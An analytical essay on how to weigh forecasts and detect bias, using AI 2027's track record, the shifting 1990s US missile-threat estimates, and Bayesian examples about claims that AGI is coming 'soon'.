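The same forecasters can expect AI capabilities to arrive sooner than they do and AI revenue to grow more slowly than it does. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their results with a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found similar errors in both.

| Forecast for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Survey of forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-year | 88% by year-end | 74.5% in mid-year, 81% at year-end |
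| Revenue | $18 billion for OpenAI | About half the true total for leading AI companies | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion | June | – | October |

A wish to make AI sound impressive would have raised both the benchmark and revenue forecasts. The forecasters overestimated benchmark performance but underestimated revenue, so a single motive can't explain both errors.

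Forecasts have tended to overestimate how quickly AI would change jobs and underestimate how quickly its revenue would grow. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton was far too early in predicting that AI would replace radiologists, although it did become useful in their work. People who extrapolate from what AI can do tend to miss what else has to change before an employer can do without staff. Companies can buy AI services long before that, so AI revenue can grow quickly while jobs change slowly.

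Performance in real work can also differ greatly from performance on a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s forecasts were more than 110 times too high by this measure. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than test tasks, but Naam also found that the gap was growing.

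*AI 2027* therefore looks far too early by Naam's measure and roughly on schedule by METR's. It could even be called too late, because Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. A critic and a supporter could each quote an accurate figure, because they disagree about whether AI's use in ordinary work or its effect on AI research better predicts what comes next.

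### Few forecasts, chosen afterwards

Hardly any individual has made enough graded forecasts to show a bias. If someone is equally likely to miss early or late, five misses will all go the same way by chance one time in 16. Forecasts about AI are also not fully independent. The superforecasters' four misses all came from the same burst of progress after 2022, so they may be little better evidence of bias than a single miss. A single slow year could likewise make everyone who expects AGI soon look biased.

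Choosing forecasts after the event makes this worse, because a critic can pick out an executive's failures and an admirer can pick out the successes. A fairer method is to grade everything in one document that the forecaster published in advance, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, preferably with someone else doing the grading.

Several important forecasts fall due in 2027. Anthropic forecast a "country of geniuses" by early in the year. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of the year, with a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work. Each forecast needs a definition that both sides accept before the deadline. Otherwise Anthropic could claim it was right by citing AI's performance in mathematics, while its critics cite everything AI still does badly.

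## Signs in the claim itself, and how to weigh them

A forecast can become more alarming because its authors changed what they are counting. In 1995, US intelligence agencies ruled out new long-range missile threats to most of the country for the next 15 years. By 1999, they warned that North Korea could test a suitable missile at any time. North Korea had made some progress, but the agencies had also changed the target, the milestone and the standard of likelihood. We can now compare each version with what North Korea later did.

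### From "will" to "could"

The CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) predicted that no country besides the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile in that period that could threaten "the contiguous 48 states or Canada". The analysts considered what countries wanted as well as what they could build. Japan, India and Israel could have built such a missile in as little as five years, but the analysts thought them unlikely to spend the money. The forecast left out Alaska and Hawaii, although the analysts believed that North Korea's Taepo Dong 2, then in development, might reach parts of both.

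Some members of Congress who wanted a national missile defence accused the intelligence agencies of playing down the missile threat. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* later suggested that the Clinton administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, investigated the members' charge and reported no evidence that politics had influenced the analysts (CIA, *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"*, 1996). The panel called the neglect of Alaska and Hawaii "foolish from every possible perspective", but thought the technical case for the main forecast was stronger than the analysts had made it sound. Congress's auditor, GAO (1996), objected that the analysts had expressed complete certainty while admitting gaps in their evidence.

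Congress then set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In its 1998 *Executive Summary*, the nine members warned that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to do so, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. In *What we did*, Garwin (1998), a physicist on the commission, explained that they had judged what these countries were capable of doing and had not predicted that they would do it.

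The U.S. intelligence agencies took the commission's recommendations into account in their next full estimate, summarised in *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999).

| | 1995 estimate | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What will happen? | What could a country do once it decided to? | What could happen, and what is likely? |
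| Territory | 48 states and Canada | All 50 states | All 50 states |
| Milestone | A deployed missile | The ability to inflict major destruction | A first flight test |
| Period | To 2010 | Five or ten years from a decision | To 2015 |
| North Korea | No such missile | About five years from a decision | The likeliest new threat |

The arms control analyst Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Ballistic Missile Threat*, told a Senate subcommittee that three of these changes explained almost all of the difference between the 1999 estimate and earlier ones. Including the tip of Alaska's island chain brought the nearest American target about 5,000 km closer. Earlier estimates had allowed five years between a missile's first test and its deployment, so a missile tested in 2005 and deployed in 2010 would now count as a threat from 2005. The third change was the prominence of "could", which some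 readers take to mean "remotely possible" and others "will". The forecast also now ran to 2015, which added five years of development, as the intelligence officer responsible mentioned in a *Statement for the Record* to the Senate.

Each change had a reasonable defence. Alaska and Hawaii are part of the United States. In support of counting from the first test, Garwin noted that North Korea had apparently tested its No Dong missile just once before deploying and selling it in large numbers. Cirincione's counterexample was the Agni missile, which India tested in 1994 but had still not put into production in 2000. The agencies were also fairly open about the changes. They wrote that counting from the first test gave dates "a few years earlier", and recorded that some analysts thought "could" gave implausible developments too much credence. But for Iran and Iraq, they gave the dates by which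 each country could test a missile before saying how much analysts disagreed about when it was likely to.

### What North Korea did next

North Korea suspended its long-range tests in September 1999, the month the estimate appeared, and ended the moratorium in 2005, according to the South China Morning Post's *Key dates in North Korea’s missile development*. The agencies had expected a Taepo Dong 2 to fly in 1999 unless politics delayed it. It flew in July 2006 and exploded after 40 seconds. A chronology from the risk consultancy RANE (2017) lists failed satellite launches in 2009 and April 2012, and a launch in December 2012 that North Korea said had succeeded.

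In July 2017 North Korea tested its first true intercontinental missile. *North Korea’s ICBM Presents ‘Global Threat’* (Davenport, 2017) reported an estimated range of 7,000 to 8,000 km, enough to reach Alaska and probably Hawaii. Reaching the other 48 states takes more than 8,000 km, according to CSIS's *North Korea’s New ICBM*. The Arms Control Association reported that experts raised the estimate to 10,500 km after a second July test, and that in November North Korea tested a missile that the US defence secretary said could hit "everywhere in the world".

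The 1995 forecast was therefore correct, with about seven years to spare. It would also have been correct if it had covered Alaska and Hawaii, because North Korea had not successfully tested a missile that could reach them by 2010. The analysts asked too narrow a question and expressed too much certainty, but their answer was still right.

The 1999 forecast is harder to grade. North Korea first flew a true intercontinental missile two years after the forecast period ended. But Thielmann points out in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, a critical 2003 review, that the new milestone also covered space rockets. The 2012 launch might therefore count. The agencies also thought Iran would probably pose such a threat by 2015 and Iraq possibly would, but neither did. They recorded three opinions on when Iran would first test a suitable missile, and the analysts who gave it less than an even chance by 2015 came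 closest.

The Rumsfeld Commission warned of a missile threat within five years, but it counted those years from a decision to acquire such missiles. Nobody outside the governments concerned could date that decision, so the passage of time could not prove the warning wrong. The commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory, which Thielmann says gave readers the strong impression that the five years had begun. When he checked the warning after five years, he found that none of the countries it named had tested a missile with even half the necessary range, and he called the report "spectacularly wrong".

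Forecasts about Iran still take this form. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) wrote that Iran could develop a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". Eight months later The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles" by 2035, although it then quoted the conditional sentence.

### Six signs in claims about AI

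A claim is easy to defend when its key word has no fixed meaning. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Windows Central reports that Sam Altman has also said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that "we never defined that". OpenAI's charter does define AGI, but a company that drops its definition can claim to have achieved AGI without showing that it has.

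An innocent explanation is that AI's abilities turned out to be too uneven for a single threshold. The Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics but 41.4% on one that resembles real office work. An honest forecaster might well abandon the old definition after seeing those results. The Gates panel's advice that intelligence analysts say at the outset what has changed since the last estimate, and why, also applies to forecasters.

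Skeptics can also move the threshold. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, argued that if AI had reached AGI, people would have stopped debating it, so the debate itself proves that AGI has not arrived. By that standard, skeptics could put off recognizing AGI indefinitely by continuing to object.

People can make a possibility sound like a prediction without writing "will". The title *AI 2027* names a year, but when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought the chance of AGI by that year was less than even. A scenario needs a date, and his group published its probabilities elsewhere, so a careful reader could find them, but many more people will have seen the title. When a claim sounds too definite, it helps to find the original, because a reporter may have removed the doubt.

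Many speakers give neither a range nor a test that could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky usually refuses to say when superintelligence will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for their forecast of slow change. They may just be unsure. The 1995 missile forecast had no probability either, and it was right, so a missing range is weak evidence of bias or error.

Withheld evidence is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative about Anthropic's speed of research, but METR had already read it. Withholding evidence is more worrying when only the person making the claim has seen it.

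Unequal scrutiny of good and bad news, which Kaufmann counts among the signs of threat inflation, is more revealing. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. As 吴 explains, people often leave out that OpenAI supplied special software that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With the test's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. The lower score is closer to what the model can do alone, while the higher one reflects a complete system. Both results are real, so someone who wants to inform people will give both.

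Speakers can also choose which success rate to cite. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. A promoter can quote the 12 hours and a critic the 70 minutes. To check for a double standard, we can ask whether the speaker used the same success rate for earlier models, or for results that pointed the other way.

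Finally, a speaker may name no observation that would change their mind. Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth and advise readers to ask anyone who discusses its promise or threat which social or political problems they are "interested in papering over". That question assumes a motive before the other person has answered. Their essay mentions no result that would make them take AGI more seriously. They could reply that the concept is too vague to test, but they could still name a concrete ability they think AI will lack in 2030.

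Sarma and colleagues write that people with long AI timelines should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. In November, METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models. If that keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about May 2027. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so a skeptic could reasonably ask for more evidence at that point, but should say now what evidence that would be. People who expect AGI soon also need a test, such as whether time horizons stop growing for a year.

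| Sign | Example from 2025–26 | Innocent explanation | Strength as evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of AGI shifts | OpenAI's "spiritual concept" | Progress was too uneven for the old definition | Strong if the change helps the speaker and they don't explain it, otherwise weak |
| "Could" becomes "will" | The title *AI 2027* | Titles and headlines have no room for probabilities | Moderate if the speaker removed the doubt, none if a reporter did |
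| No range or test of failure | Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates | Honest uncertainty | Weak, because careful people do this too |
| Evidence withheld | Anthropic's redactions | Competitors could use the evidence | Weak if an independent expert has seen it, moderate if not |
| Unequal scrutiny | Quoting Astra's 99.9% without its 62.7% | The speaker thinks one test is more realistic | Strong if the speaker changes standards to suit the result |
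| No observation that would change the speaker's mind | Hanna and Bender on the "myth" of AGI | The idea is too vague to test | Weak at first, moderate if the speaker refuses when asked |

### Discounting a claim without discarding it

A reader who finds some of these signs still has to decide how much weight to give the claim. Suppose (all figures here are invented) that the reader thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and an expert says it will come "soon", meaning by that date. Honest experts make mistakes, so suppose they say "soon" 80% of the time when AGI is coming by 2030 and 20% of the time when it isn't. The statement is then four times as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 4). The reader multiplies the starting odds of 1:1 by 4 to get 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

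Now suppose the expert works for a company that is raising money, and has a 50% chance of saying "soon" regardless of the evidence. If AGI is coming by 2030, they will say "soon" 90% of the time (50% plus half of the honest expert's 80%). If it isn't, they will still say "soon" 60% of the time (50% plus half of 20%). The likelihood ratio falls to 90/60, or 1.5, so the reader should move from 50% to only 60%.

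If the same person says "late", they aren't someone who would have said "soon" regardless. They will say "late" 10% of the time if AGI is coming by 2030 and 40% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is still 4, this time in favour of a later date.

| Chance that the speaker would say "soon" regardless | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Reader's probability after hearing "soon" | Reader's probability after hearing "late" |
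|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | The speaker never says it |

However strongly a reader suspects that a company would say "soon" regardless of the truth, hearing it shouldn't take them below the 50% they started with. A claim that the company would make in any case isn't evidence either way. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AGI must be far away because a company says it is close, unless the company is more likely to say "soon" when it is false, perhaps because its research has stalled and it badly needs money. Even if it said "soon" 90% of the time when that was false and 80% when it was true, the reader should fall only to 47%.

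The last column shows that statements against interest carry weight because we don't have to discount them, not because they tell us more than an honest expert's statement would. Garwin opposed the national missile defence that the Rumsfeld report helped to promote, so his signature is better evidence for the report than the signature of a member who wanted the system. But it supports only what he said he was signing, a judgement about what North Korea and Iran had the capacity to do.

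We also have to identify the speaker's interest correctly. In the summer of 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). A company that stops using the term avoids missing a deadline for it, so the remark may deserve less weight, even though it sounds like a statement against interest from the head of a company founded to build AGI.

Estimating how likely someone would be to say "soon" regardless of the evidence takes judgement, but their past statements can help. In January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast to a later date, which someone who always said "soon" would not have done. Claims from a speaker who has named the same early date through good and bad news deserve less weight.

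### Signs with a common cause

Each sign in a claim should raise our estimate of the chance that the speaker would have made the claim whether or not it was true. Suppose we start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and find a sign that is twice as common among such speakers as among honest ones. The odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. One sign makes only a small difference to the forecast. A reader who gave "soon" a 50% chance before hearing the claim should end at 65% instead of 70%, because the likelihood ratio of "soon" falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

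Signs of bias that usually appear together should not be counted as separate evidence. Someone who treats AGI as a spiritual concept has no fixed definition, no test of failure and no observation that would change their mind. But anyone without a definition will also lack the other two, whether they are biased or just vague, so the others add almost nothing once we have counted the missing definition. Suppose the odds of bias start at 1 to 4, and each sign would double them on its own. Treating all three as independent would raise the probability of bias to 67%, when it should stay near 33%. Before counting another sign, we should ask how much more common it is among biased speakers than honest ones when both already show the first.

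The three changes in the 1999 missile estimate have the same problem. All made the threat look closer, which would be suspicious if the agencies had made each decision separately. But the agencies were responding to one commission that had told them to expect less warning, so the changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Repeated claims can also share a source. The US annual threat assessment for 2026 contains nearly the same sentence about Iran and 2035 as the Defense Intelligence Agency's page from the year before, judging by the quotation in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. Someone who read both, and then the Washington Times, would have seen one judgement three times. Similarly, if five company leaders say "soon" after seeing the same test results, and we give each a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios gives 7.6,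 nearly twice that of an honest expert. Their agreement deserves that much weight only if each has separate evidence and a separate reason for saying "soon".
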